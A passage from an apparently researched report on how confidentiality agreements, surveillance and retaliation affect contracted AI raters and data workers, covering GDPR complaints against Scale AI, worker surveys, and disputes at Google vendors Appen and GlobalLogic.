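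On 27 October, the privacy group noyb announced five complaints against Scale AI over some of the company's data collection, in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). noyb brought each complaint for an individual worker, according to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026). Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators, because Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU and so no single regulator takes the lead.

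The complaints make three allegations:

- Tracking tools from companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while people worked on Outlier. Researchers counted as many as 19 trackers, according to a Reuters story that Popular AI cites, and found activity records from which someone could reconstruct a work session.
- Scale AI put workers through repeated biometric identity checks, carried out by a firm called Persona, without a proper legal basis.
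- Scale AI did not answer workers who asked for their own data.

No regulator has ruled on any of this. Scale AI calls the claims unfounded and inaccurate, and says it discloses its practices and requires workers' consent. However, Popular AI notes that Scale AI's screen-monitoring notice gives the company's "legitimate interests" as the legal basis, rather than consent.

The allegation about unanswered requests may matter most to a rater who wants to report a fault. The two Sama moderators used the same kind of request to recover their NDAs. If a vendor can ignore such requests, a rater who loses her account after complaining cannot find out what the vendor recorded about her or why it removed her.

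Scale AI has a serious reason to check identities. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including accounts on Outlier, and a lab that pays for a German-speaking physician needs to know it is getting one. A complaint about a guideline doesn't need the same proof of identity, because the lab can read the guideline and judge for itself. Yet under its privacy policy, Scale AI may collect the personal information people provide when they report misuse or legal violations. Unless a project has something like the anonymous hotline on NVIDIA's project, a rater should expect her name to go with her report.

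Scale AI's policy allows the company to give customers a rater's name, location, education and qualifications, to match her with projects or to show that it has checked her identity. The company may also pass on her comments, questions and feedback about tasks and AI models. Under this policy, Scale AI could tell a lab that an odd rating on a heart-attack question came from a nurse, and send the lab her explanation. The policy does not require it to do either, but a lab that lacks this information could ask for it in its contract with the vendor.

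Some marketplaces are more open. OpenTrain AI's *Terms of Service* define a client as someone who may find, hire, manage or pay workers through the site, which implies that clients and workers can deal with each other directly. But if a vendor identifies a project only by a code name, a rater may not know which lab she is working for, and so couldn't write to it even if her contract allowed her to.

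### Why labs want secrecy

Labs have good reasons to keep much of this work confidential. Raters see models before release, and they often work for several platforms within a few months, perhaps on projects for rival labs. A competitor could learn from the guidelines what a lab considers a good answer, without paying for the research behind it. American and European law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a lab that let thousands of contractors circulate its guidelines could lose that protection. Platforms can also leak information. Tighanimine and colleagues cite a 2025 Business Insider investigation that found Scale AI had exposed sensitive client data in public Google Docs.

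Users' privacy is an even stronger reason for confidentiality. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read and rate answers to real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation attached. The reviewers do not see usernames, and OpenAI uses a model to remove personal information, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can still get through. Some prompts come with a summary of what the user has asked before, which may include where the user lives. People have told ChatGPT things they would tell a therapist, and some asked it to keep them private. A reviewer who posted one of these conversations to prove a point about a guideline could seriously harm someone who never agreed to take part.

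Secrecy can also protect the ratings. Careless raters could pass quality-control tasks if the answers circulated. People might use published safety guidelines to write requests that fall just outside the rules. A harmful output can be dangerous to share, even as evidence. It is unclear how often any of this happens. NVIDIA published its guidelines together with the data, which suggests that some guidelines can safely become public, at least after a project has finished. That example does not show that guidelines for testing whether a model helps with weapons would be safe to publish.

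These reasons support some of the clauses above much better than others. Privacy justifies forbidding raters to email users' conversations to themselves or keep them at home. That rule deprives raters of evidence, but a vendor could solve this by letting them attach the task to a complaint inside its own system. OpenAI already does something similar for certain problems. According to Cox, an instruction guide requires reviewers to escalate tasks with potential safety concerns or personal information.

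The case for stopping raters from talking to each other is weaker. Raters on the same project already have the same guidelines, so discussing them with each other reveals no trade secrets. It makes sense to stop raters from comparing answers while a task is open, because their ratings would no longer be independent. But they could discuss whether a rule makes sense without sharing their ratings. Scale AI's guidelines don't distinguish between these two kinds of discussion and restrict all discussion of projects to approved channels.

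A ban on raters contacting the lab is even harder to justify, because the guidelines and the model's outputs are the lab's own secrets. A vendor may fear that the lab will hire its raters directly, which is an ordinary commercial worry that a narrower clause against poaching could address. It may also fear that the lab will hear about its mistakes, but that is a reason for the lab to want the messages. A lab might still prefer one contact at the vendor to thousands of emails, but it could set up a mailbox for raters without making direct contact a breach.

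None of the reasons justifies keeping a worker's hours, pay or performance targets secret, which Sama's clause 1 apparently requires. It is also hard to see what legitimate secret a company protects by forbidding people to discuss the terms of their own contracts.

A better agreement would set different time limits for different types of information. A guideline for a model that the lab has since replaced may be worthless to competitors after a year or two, while a user's medical history is still private after ten. A five-year limit is probably too long for the guideline and too short for the medical history. Injunctions make more sense for real secrets than for other information, because no payment can make a published conversation private again. Threatening a worker with an injunction for disclosing the length of a shift is out of proportion.

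The Project Lily story shows how the useful part of a disclosure can be separated from the harmful part. Someone gave 404 Media, the news site Cox writes for, access to guides, internal chat channels and real prompts, very probably in breach of a confidentiality agreement. Cox described the project and quoted a guide, but quoted none of the prompts, to protect sources. Readers still learned that contractors may read their chats. An agreement that protected only users' conversations would have allowed most of what the article revealed. OpenAI might reply that the guides were secrets too, and a competitor would probably find them more useful than any single chat.

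### What the wording cannot settle

Contracts show what companies are allowed to do, but not how often they do it. A firm with the right to seek an injunction may never have sought one, and a vendor allowed to share feedback with customers may share all of it or none. The public documents are also a poor sample. Two come from moderators at one company, others are web pages anyone can read, and the agreements companies guard most closely are the least likely to become public.

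A clause that no company ever enforces can still keep people quiet. Suppose a rater believes that talking to a journalist carries a 1% chance of a $50,000 legal bill. Her expected cost is $500, about seven times the $70 expected cost of removal in the earlier example. The 1% and the $50,000 are assumptions, but the threat's effect depends only on what she believes, and she may have got the 1% from the tone of the contract. Another rater may have clicked through the same terms without reading them and feel no restraint. A third may wrongly think the NDA forbids her to question a guideline even in the vendor's own channel. Since all three would have the same contract, only the raters themselves can explain why they spoke or kept silent.

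## What surveys and interviews with raters have found

Researchers have asked hundreds of data workers about their jobs, but mostly about pay, stress and job insecurity. They have rarely asked what workers do after noticing a bad guideline or a dangerous answer. Most of the evidence on whether workers stay silent about such problems therefore comes from remarks in interviews and from the number of workers who refused to be interviewed.

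The study by AWU-CWA and TechEquity has the most detailed American figures. Between April and July 2025, the researchers tried out a questionnaire on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, which organises people who work for Google's parent company, including those employed by vendors. They then posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks. They got 160 responses and interviewed 15 respondents for about an hour each. Adults living in the United States could take part if they had done data work for AI in the previous six months, so the sample includes some labelers and moderators as well as raters. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. On the opening page of the questionnaire, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, the researchers told respondents that the results would support organisations "working to build worker power".

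### Unclear standards and too little time

Only 14% of respondents thought their employer had made it completely clear how to stay in good standing. Half found the metrics somewhat unclear, and 36% very unclear. Nearly a third (31%) had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, said the platform never explains its suspensions.

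Unexplained suspensions may lead raters to overestimate the risk of complaining. The published results do not show how many suspensions followed a complaint, so the 31% figure does not measure that risk.

Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an AET, and more than half of these felt it was often too short to complete the task accurately. More than 60% skipped or escalated tasks for lack of time at least once in a while, and 33% did so frequently every week. Escalating a task means sending a message to the vendor, so these figures are the survey's closest measure of how often raters use an internal channel. But they also count skipped tasks, from which the vendor may learn only that someone else has to do the task.

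Taking longer can cost a rater money. One Telus worker described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours, with no pay for any extra time. A former Outlier worker had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if the attempt failed. Paying only for failures by the model could tempt raters to report marginal ones. These accounts show that raters feel rushed, but measuring how much accuracy suffers requires experiments.

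The study's headline figure is that 87% of respondents regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training, but this counts everyone who did not answer "never". In the detailed results, 20% said this happened several times a day, 26% several times a week and 37% at least once a month, while 13% said never. (The remaining 4% are unexplained.) The 46% who said it happened at least several times a week are a better measure of "regularly", since the 87% includes people who got such tasks as little as once a month.

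Even at 46%, labs would be receiving many ratings from people who doubt they can judge the task. The survey did not establish how many of them told anyone. A Telus worker said his employer scored raters every week with quality-control tasks but trained them only on ordinary cases. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover the range of answers she had to rate.

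Some respondents also said what they thought was wrong with the guidelines. A fact checker in Florida described three or four revisions in quick succession that wasted hundreds of hours of work, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. Although the 75% figure is only one person's guess, it is good evidence that this rater had noticed a problem a lab would want to know about.

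### What happened when raters objected

A rater in Arkansas, employed by GlobalLogic through the subcontractor Cynet, had a task in which a model recommended the herbal supplement ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements that some psychiatric drugs can cause. The rater called the advice "completely false" and worried that such answers could lead people to treat themselves and delay seeing a doctor.

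AWU-CWA and TechEquity did not check the medical claim. Some clinical trials have found that ginkgo extract reduces the symptoms, so the model may have overstated a possible treatment rather than invented one. A physician at the lab could have assessed the claim, but only if the worker's warning reached the lab. The study does not record how the worker rated the answer, whether the worker told anyone at Cynet, GlobalLogic or Google, or whether anyone changed the model. The story shows that raters see outputs they consider dangerous, but it is not evidence that the reporting channel failed.

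In other interviews, workers did object. Someone without business expertise marked down a response by a former Outlier worker who had it. The worker could appeal, but managers often advised against it, because appeals took a lot of work and it was easier to raise an average score by doing more good tasks. An expert who hears this learns that the vendor will not spend time finding out who was right. Nobody threatened this worker, so the belief that appealing is futile explains the case better than fear does.

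Another former Outlier worker lost access for three months over an alleged breach of the community guidelines and got what looked like an automated reply from support. The worker then wrote a farewell message to a favourite manager, who got the account restored. A rater known to everyone only by a code would have had no personal contact to help correct what was apparently an automated mistake.

Workers can also hide a tool's faults by repairing them. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, said her team spent about a quarter of the day answering the client's complaints about errors. The client wanted proof that its own AI tool had introduced them, so the writers searched old versions of the text. The client learned about some of the tool's faults this way, but the writers were supposed to fix every error before delivery, so it would learn only of those they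 missed.

The clearest account of fear comes from a worker in Texas with post-traumatic stress disorder, who handled disturbing material for the staffing firm Digitive. The worker said the worst part was having to stay silent and carry on, because complaining could mean losing the job at any moment. The worker was talking about personal distress, but someone too afraid to report that may not report a fault in a model either. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* cites press reports that GlobalLogic raters who had complained about pay and conditions lost their jobs in 2025.

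Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on their treatment of workers, found a more mixed picture at Appen, another large vendor. It studied Appen's site in Imus, in the Philippines, where about 1,400 people label data and moderate content. It surveyed 129 of them between November 2024 and February 2025 and interviewed 14. One in five survey respondents struggled to meet their targets and were reprimanded for it. One worker said people who told managers they could not handle the workload risked losing their jobs, and that managers usually answered that the client pays. An annotator Fairwork calls Carlos had seen colleagues dismissed after complaining, and said workers on some projects feared retaliation.

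Yet several interviewees called their managers supportive, and workers generally thought the company's policies against harassment and abuse of authority were effective. Fairwork gave Appen full marks for fair management, which requires that workers not be disadvantaged for voicing concerns. That score and Carlos's account can both be true if the policy is sound but some project managers ignore it. A lab that read only the score would not learn about his fear. His story alone might suggest that the whole site was afraid, but Fairwork published no figure for how many workers felt as he did.

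### Why most workers turned Equidem down

The best-known evidence that NDAs silence data workers is a count of people who refused to talk. For *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), the human rights organisation Equidem interviewed 113 data labelers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. The interviews ran from August to October 2024, according to Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*. Of the 113, 42 worked for firms under contract to Meta, 24 for firms serving ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and 17 for firms serving OpenAI. Most of the interviewees were therefore probably not rating chatbots.

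*How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, 2025) reports that 75 of the 105 workers Equidem approached in Colombia declined to take part (71%), as did 68 of 110 in Kenya (62%). Organisers and union leaders told Equidem that NDAs were the reason. A Colombian who used to label data on a Meta contract said people were too scared even to say the word "NDA". Bhattacharjee is Equidem's head of research and Shivakumar is a consultant who works with it. Their article argues for narrower NDAs.

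The organisers know these workers well, and their explanation is plausible. Sama's NDA, for example, was broad enough to frighten workers who read it. But the organisers were speaking on behalf of the people who refused. The published counts also don't show how many people would have refused without an NDA, and some people will always decline to discuss their work with a stranger. If half of the people approached would have refused anyway, that accounts for 55 of the 68 refusals in Kenya and about 52 of the 75 in Colombia, which leaves roughly 13 and 23 for NDAs and all other reasons. If only a fifth would have refused anyway, the remainder is 46 in Kenya and 54 in Colombia.

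Workers may also fear losing their jobs, whatever their contracts allow. Most members of Kenya's Data Labelers Association keep their membership secret because they fear repercussions from the platforms, its vice-president Ephantus Kanyugi said in WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. An NDA is unlikely to explain this secrecy, since joining an association does not by itself reveal a client's secrets. Migrants can have even more to lose. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Data Workers' Inquiry* describes data workers in Germany whose residence permits depend on their contracts.

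Employers can also punish people without removing them. Altiorem describes a worker in Ghana whose bonus made up 72% of his income. If a manager could withhold that bonus, the worker could lose most of his pay and still have his job. Finally, some moderators have spent months looking at violence and may not want to describe it.

A vendor could separate these reasons by releasing its workers from their NDAs for one study and seeing whether refusals fell. Fairwork's study of Appen came fairly close. Appen's managers emailed the invitation to all workers and posted it on notice boards, and the researchers promised confidentiality and paid participants more than the local living wage. Even so, only about 9% of the workforce responded. This figure cannot be compared directly with Equidem's, because ignoring a notice is easier than refusing a person, and some workers may distrust a survey their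 boss recommends. But it shows that most workers may stay out of a study even when their employer encourages them to join.

NDAs did not silence everyone. Equidem, a human rights organisation, spoke to 42 people in Kenya and 30 in Colombia, if everyone who did not refuse gave an interview. One of the Kenyans, a labeler called Onyango, said his NDA stopped him from sharing anything with his family, but he was still willing to talk to Equidem. Equidem used pseudonyms, which may have helped.

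In all these cases, workers refused to talk to outsiders. A worker who won't talk to Equidem may still complain to a team lead every week, so the number of refusals is little evidence of whether labs hear about faults.

### Workers who studied their own workplaces

The Data Workers' Inquiry paid data workers to do the research themselves. According to Miceli, Dinika and colleagues in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, 25 workers from ten countries chose their own questions, interviewed colleagues and produced 21 works between 2023 and 2025, including reports, podcasts, comics and films. Each worker got training and €35 an hour for 50 to 70 hours. Local lawyers checked each work before publication.

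Three content moderators at Telus Digital in Germany had signed strict NDAs but named both Telus and its client, Meta, in a podcast. They used pseudonyms and had their voices distorted. They also recorded in German, because their accents in English might have identified them. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan who works from Colombia for several platforms, published a film under her own name but, after consulting other workers, left out the names of the platforms and their clients.

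The public learned a good deal about working conditions from both the podcast and the film. A lab that heard the podcast would know which vendor to question, but not which workers to ask for details. After seeing the film, a lab could contact Fuentes Anaya but would not know whether her account concerned its own projects. Some of the workers risked their jobs or a lawsuit by breaking NDAs, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Dual roles in the Data Workers' Inquiry project*.

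The Inquiry can reveal things that an outside survey would miss, because people tell colleagues what they wouldn't tell a researcher, but it can't show how common those things are. It recruited only workers involved in organising, partly for safety, since experienced organisers know the risks and have people to turn to. They are probably also more willing than most to speak up. The workers chose their own topics, so their works deal mainly with pay, insecurity and trauma. That fits the theory of self-interested silence, but the works would look much the same if the workers had reported every model fault to their vendors and saved their other grievances for the public.

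### Who ends up in the sample

Recruiting through unions and activist networks probably brings in people with grievances. Fear keeps others from taking part, and they may have the worst grievances. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 raters, or 30%, have noticed a serious fault and kept quiet about it, and 2% of the other 700 answer a survey, giving 14 responses. If the silent raters are angry and answer at twice that rate, they add 12 responses, and their share appears to be 46%. If they are frightened and answer at half the rate, they add only 3, and their share appears to be 18%. A larger survey with the same difference in response rates would reduce the random error but not this bias.

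AWU-CWA and TechEquity's sample has signs of both effects. The researchers recruited through worker networks, but some cautious people did answer, since 10% of respondents would not name their employer. The six-month rule excluded anyone who had lost this kind of work earlier and not found more, including anyone removed for complaining. The report also has small errors, such as describing the 31% who had been suspended as "nearly a quarter", so its figures are best read as approximate.

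Scale AI paid for a survey that used a sounder method to choose whom to contact. For *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), the consultancy Oxford Economics emailed a random selection of American annotators on Scale AI's Outlier platform in October 2025 and kept 914 responses after quality checks. These annotators sounded much happier. For example, 64% thought the work offered good opportunities for progression, while most of the workers AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed saw no clear way to advance.

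Both pictures may be accurate, since the two samples came from different workforces and only some of the union study's respondents worked for Scale AI. But although annotators were invited to the Oxford Economics survey at random, those who answered may not be representative, and Oxford Economics gives no response rate in its account of the survey's design. Annotators may also have hesitated to criticise the company whose platform they were working on, even anonymously. The survey was mainly about who annotators are, why they do the work and what they hope to do next.

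| Study | Who took part | How researchers found them | Who is probably missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | 160 American data workers | Social media and worker networks | People outside those networks, or out of the work for over six months |
| Equidem | 113 labelers and moderators in four countries | Direct approaches | People too frightened, busy or uninterested to talk |
| Miceli and colleagues | 25 workers in ten countries | Existing contacts | Workers with no part in organising |
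| Fairwork | 129 workers at one Appen site | Flyers, emails and notice boards | Most of the site's workforce |
| Oxford Economics | 914 American annotators on Outlier | Emails to a random selection | Workers at other vendors, and anyone who ignored the email |

Surveys and interviews like these can show that a problem exists. Several raters independently described unexplained suspensions, short time limits and pointless appeals, and it is unlikely that they all invented them. These methods provide much weaker evidence of how common the problems are across the industry, and weaker evidence still of what causes them.

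### Faults noticed, reported and fixed

None of these studies tracks how many raters noticed a fault, how many reported it, and what the vendor or lab did next. The newer *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), from Germany's development agency GIZ, may not fill this gap. It finds that NDAs routinely prevent workers from reporting harms, but according to CommBox's summary, it draws on desk research, existing data and consultations in Asia and Africa rather than a new survey of raters.

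In the union survey, 74% of respondents were concerned that AI spreads disinformation, which suggests that many raters care about more than their own pay. But a rater can have this general worry about AI without ever having seen a fault in a particular task.

A better survey would ask each rater whether she told anyone about the last guideline or output that seemed seriously wrong, whom she told, and whether anything changed. It would include former raters, because those who lost their work after complaining are no longer on a vendor's mailing list. It would still not show what happened to most complaints after they reached the vendor, since raters seldom learn whether the vendor passed them on. Vendors could trace those complaints through their own records of escalations, support messages and account closures, and labs could check how many they received.

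## Google's contracted raters from 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, raters who worked on Google's products complained to their vendors, a vendor's parent company, each other, journalists and Congress. The main disputes were at the Australian vendor Appen and at GlobalLogic, a vendor owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. The Alphabet Workers Union supported the raters at both, though it had no formal right to bargain for them. Much of what the public knows comes from the union or from workers who spoke to reporters, because the vendors have said very little.

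### From pay to chatbot quality

The raters at Appen first campaigned for better pay. Google publicises minimum standards for its contractors, including $15 an hour and health care, but the union said these raters did not get them. The union held rallies on both US coasts and delivered a petition. Fortune (2023) reported that in February 2023 the union announced a raise for as many as 5,000 workers. The campaign probably helped, but Appen also had its own reason to pay more, because it wanted more hours from its raters that spring. No published account mentions anyone losing work over the petition.

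Raters began to get AI tasks in January 2023, as Google was preparing its chatbot Bard. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) draws on interviews with six people then working on Google contracts and on some of their instructions. Raters assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise, and sometimes had only three minutes for a task. One answer, which was supposed to list words that could be made from seven letters, began with "wagon" and then repeated "WOKE" 42 times.

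Another answer opened with a phrase about a knowledge cutoff in September 2021, which people associated with OpenAI's GPT-4. A rival's text might have got into Bard's training data, which Google would have needed to know, or Google might have included a rival's answer on purpose to compare it with Bard's. The raters could not tell which explanation was right, because nobody had told them where the answers came from. Google told Alba that it did not train Bard on ChatGPT's output.

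They could raise such things with Google only in a comments box on each task. The box works for reporting one strange answer, but not for complaining about time limits on thousands of tasks. A comment that takes 30 seconds to write also uses up a sixth of a three-minute task. The raters told Alba that they did not know where their feedback went and that Google had never contacted them directly about the AI work.

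### Ed Stackhouse's letter

In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater, warned in a letter to a Senate hearing on AI that the speed of the work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. In *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker* (2023), he later explained that raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten minutes to verify. If they were too slow, an automated system could lock them out of paid work for days or weeks. Handing back too many tasks could also get them locked out, so most did what they could in the time they had and moved on.

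Stackhouse gave varying figures for how much time raters had. Fortune's *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023) quotes him saying that a rater might get two minutes for something that needed 15. Even by his mildest figures, raters had less than a third of the time they needed. Google disputed that an AI flagged raters for exceeding time targets, and said Appen was responsible for reviewing their performance.

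Whether the time was too short depends on what Google wanted the ratings for. Under the guidelines, raters had to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a "quick web search", and could score helpfulness without a rigorous fact check. In one worked example, the model misdated Michael Jackson's film *Moonwalker* by five years, which counted as a minor error. Google told Alba that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. On this account, Stackhouse was judging the time allowed against a more demanding task than Google had set.

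But if a rater with ten years' experience misunderstood the task, newer raters probably did too. Some would have been checking facts while others judged tone, so their scores would have measured different things. Google could have learned this by talking to Stackhouse, even if it rejected his complaint.

Google also said that ratings don't directly affect its models' output and are only one of the ways it improves accuracy. That may well be true, but hurried ratings can still do harm. If raters consistently miss wrong drug doses in a chatbot's answers, a test based on their scores could make a dangerous version look as good as a safe one.

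### Dismissed and reinstated

On 31 May, Appen emailed Stackhouse and five other raters that it had eliminated their positions "due to business conditions". The workers told Alba that they had just been offered bonuses for working longer hours. Minutes before the dismissals, they also received a copy of an unsigned NDA, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023). The workers still went public within two weeks.

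On 14 June the union filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that handles complaints about retaliation against workers who organise. The Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023) says the charges named Google and Appen as joint employers. They alleged that the companies fired the six for protected activity, forbade them to discuss the dismissals publicly and threatened that wages might fall if workers unionised. Nine days later, Appen told the six they would get their jobs back, with back pay.

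The offers of extra hours make "business conditions" a weak explanation for the dismissals. Still, the dismissals are poor evidence that Appen was punishing warnings about Bard specifically, because the six had also been organising over pay, and the letter combined complaints about working conditions with a warning about the product. Appen may have objected to the organising, the publicity, the criticism of Bard or all three. It did not answer Alba's questions, and the reinstatement came without a finding by the NLRB. Google called the matter a dispute between Appen and its workers, and said it respected their right to join a union.

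The dismissals could frighten other raters whatever the reason for them. Stackhouse said after his return that "the threat of termination is always there". His colleague Michelle Curtis was more hopeful, and thought she would not have got her job back if she had acted alone. Both may be right, since a union may help a dismissed rater win her job back, but a rater who quietly questions a guideline on her own has nobody to file a charge for her.

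A complaint at another vendor may have worked faster. Accenture briefly moved workers who had been writing answers for Bard to reviewing obscene and graphic prompts. Alba reports that the project abruptly ended for the American team after one worker complained to human resources. Accenture would not discuss its client's work, so it is unclear whether the complaint caused this. If it did, it changed who did the work, but nothing suggests that it changed Google's rules.

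Stackhouse's argument also reached Google through Congress. In September 2023 Representative Pramila Jayapal and Senator Edward Markey led a group of legislators who wrote to nine AI companies, including Google, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies* (2023). The Office of Sen. Edward Markey's *Letter to Artificial Intelligence Companies on Data Worker Labor Conditions* (2023) said that poor conditions can undermine the quality of AI systems, partly because workers have little time to assess a chatbot's answers. Google's managers were therefore likely to read the warning about time pressure, though a letter from legislators cannot by itself make a company give raters more time.

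### Google ends its contract with Appen

In January 2024 Google told Appen that it would end their contract, and all projects had to stop by 19 March. The Alphabet Workers Union estimated in *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024) that at least 2,000 workers in the United States and Canada would be affected. Any of the six reinstated raters who were still working on Google projects at Appen would have lost that work too.

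Google said it was reviewing suppliers across the company to make its vendor operations as efficient as possible, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Part Ways With Key Partner In Bard Development*. In its statement, the union criticised the lack of severance pay and transparency but did not accuse Google of ending the contract because raters had organised. The contract ended about nine months after the reinstatement, but that timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation, and cancelling a global contract would be an expensive way to get rid of a few critics.

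The cancellation shows how much a vendor can depend on one lab. Appen's *Update on cost management* (2024) put its 2023 revenue from Google at $82.8 million, which the union said was about a third of the company's total. Appen kept 26% of that revenue, or about $21.5 million, after paying its crowd of workers. A vendor in that position has a reason not to annoy its client. It might pass on a complaint about a broken tool, but hesitate to say that the client's guidelines are bad or that its deadlines are producing careless ratings.

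### The end of the skip rule

GlobalLogic was by then another important supplier of Google's raters. Half a dozen people who had worked there told The Christian Science Monitor that the pay was slightly above the minimum wage and that the career opportunities they were promised never appeared. In late 2024, a rule about expertise drew wider attention.

GlobalLogic's raters had been allowed to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it, as quoted by Android Authority. The new rule told them not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, and to rate the parts they understood and note their lack of expertise. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a rater with no scientific background could previously have skipped. Raters could still skip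 a task if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful, according to Kowatek's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*.

All three accounts rely on internal material that the news site TechCrunch had seen. According to Techzine, GlobalLogic presented the change as coming from Google. A supervisor at GlobalLogic could therefore sympathize with a rater who objected and still have no power to restore the old rule.

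Google replied that its raters do a wide range of tasks across many products and give valuable feedback on more than an answer's content. This argument has some merit, because a person without medical training can see when an answer about the heart ignores half the question, contradicts itself or is impossible to follow. Google lost that feedback whenever a rater skipped a task under the old rule. Some raters may also have skipped questions they could have handled.

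A rater may not know which parts of an answer she has failed to understand. If she does not know the right dose, a fluent answer with a wrong one can look clear to her, and she may give it a high score in good faith and add the required note.

Whether the new rule improves or damages the data depends largely on what Google does with the notes. As an invented example, suppose specialists pick the more accurate of two answers 90% of the time and other raters do so 55% of the time. Suppose also that skipped prompts used to go to specialists, and that one prompt in ten now goes to a rater who would have skipped it. If Google ignores the notes, accuracy falls from 90% to 55% on those prompts and to 86.5% overall. If Google uses the notes to send the factual question to a specialist, accuracy stays at 90% and Google also gets another opinion on the writing.

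The note was therefore potentially a feedback channel, and in some ways a better one than skipping, because it put the rater's reason in words beside the rating it qualified. A lab that knew her only by a worker ID could learn from it that she had no background in cardiology. She could also admit this without giving up the task, which removed one of the usual penalties for honesty. Google could have counted the notes by subject and hired specialists for the subjects with the most notes.

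But the rule invited raters only to report their own limits, not to question the guideline. A rater could presumably have added that nobody without medical training should rate cardiology answers. Neither Google nor GlobalLogic has said publicly what happened to the notes, so it is unknown whether anyone would have read this. If nobody read them, the notes mainly let raters record their doubts before giving a score that the lab would use anyway.

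### A pay survey at GlobalLogic

In January 2025 GlobalLogic had about 1,800 raters on Google's products. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that generalists started at $16 an hour, while "super raters", who usually had a master's degree or doctorate, earned $20 or more. People hired through staffing agencies got about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages. Some raters had been organising with the Alphabet Workers Union since early 2024, according to HR Grapevine (2025).

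Ricardo Levario, who had spent almost a decade working in elementary schools, was one of the first 25 super raters. He often graded and rewrote AI answers. On 21 January, he and other union members used the company's social channels to send all their colleagues a survey about pay and working conditions. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic banned the use of those channels during working hours.

The union says GlobalLogic forbade discussion of wages while allowing other topics unrelated to work. In a recording that supports this allegation, a manager encourages raters to keep chatting about films, books, food and pets, but says that money, days off and benefits are not appropriate to share with everyone. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) quotes the same manager as calling these subjects "more of a one-on-one thing". Raters could still complain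 to a manager individually, but they had lost the easiest way to find out whether their colleagues had the same complaint.

The day after the meeting, Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 on Monday morning, and by 1 p.m. Levario had lost his job.

GlobalLogic may have fired Levario for complaining to Hitachi, as the four-hour gap suggests, or managers may already have decided to dismiss him over the survey. Levario says the company told him he had broken the policy on social channels. The union says he lost his job for starting conversations about pay. Internal messages from the days before that Monday would help settle the question, but none have become public.

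Soon afterwards, GlobalLogic fired Michael Bailey, another super rater. When his team heard that its workload would increase, he said it would be nice if their laid-off colleagues were still there to help. A team leader told him that nobody was restricting his right to speak about conditions, but that there was a time and place for it. At a later disciplinary meeting, which Bailey recorded with consent, he was told that his efforts to "rally the troops" were having a bad effect and that he had to choose whether to comply. He shared the recording in a private chat for union members and was fired after a leader got into the chat and saw it. Fraizer also reports that GlobalLogic fired a third worker, who had warned colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their right to join the union.

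These accounts are good evidence that open organising at GlobalLogic was risky, but much weaker evidence about what happened to raters who criticised a model. Levario's survey was about pay and conditions, Bailey's remark was about workload, and the third worker's warning was about the union. No public account describes GlobalLogic dismissing someone just for reporting a bad answer or a faulty guideline. Such a dismissal might never reach the press, since the rater would be less likely to have the support of a union and a reporter.

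Not every act of defiance ended in dismissal. Rachael Sawyer, a subcontractor who trained Google's AI to filter hateful and violent content, refused to sign a waiver acknowledging that the work could harm her mental health. GlobalLogic seems not to have pursued the matter, and she later criticised the company to Fraizer under her own name, but her working conditions stayed the same.

The restrictions on talking may have affected the quality of the work, even though the dispute was about pay. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic forbade content moderators to ask each other "too many questions" while expecting 97% accuracy. Fraizer does not say how many was too many, and the company may have wanted to keep the moderators' judgements independent. But 97% accuracy allows only three errors in 100 tasks. If five of those tasks are ambiguous and a moderator guesses right half the time, she will make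 an average of 2.5 errors on those five alone. Colleagues might have known how to handle the ambiguous cases. They might also have told her that they found the same guideline confusing, which would be useful for Google to know.

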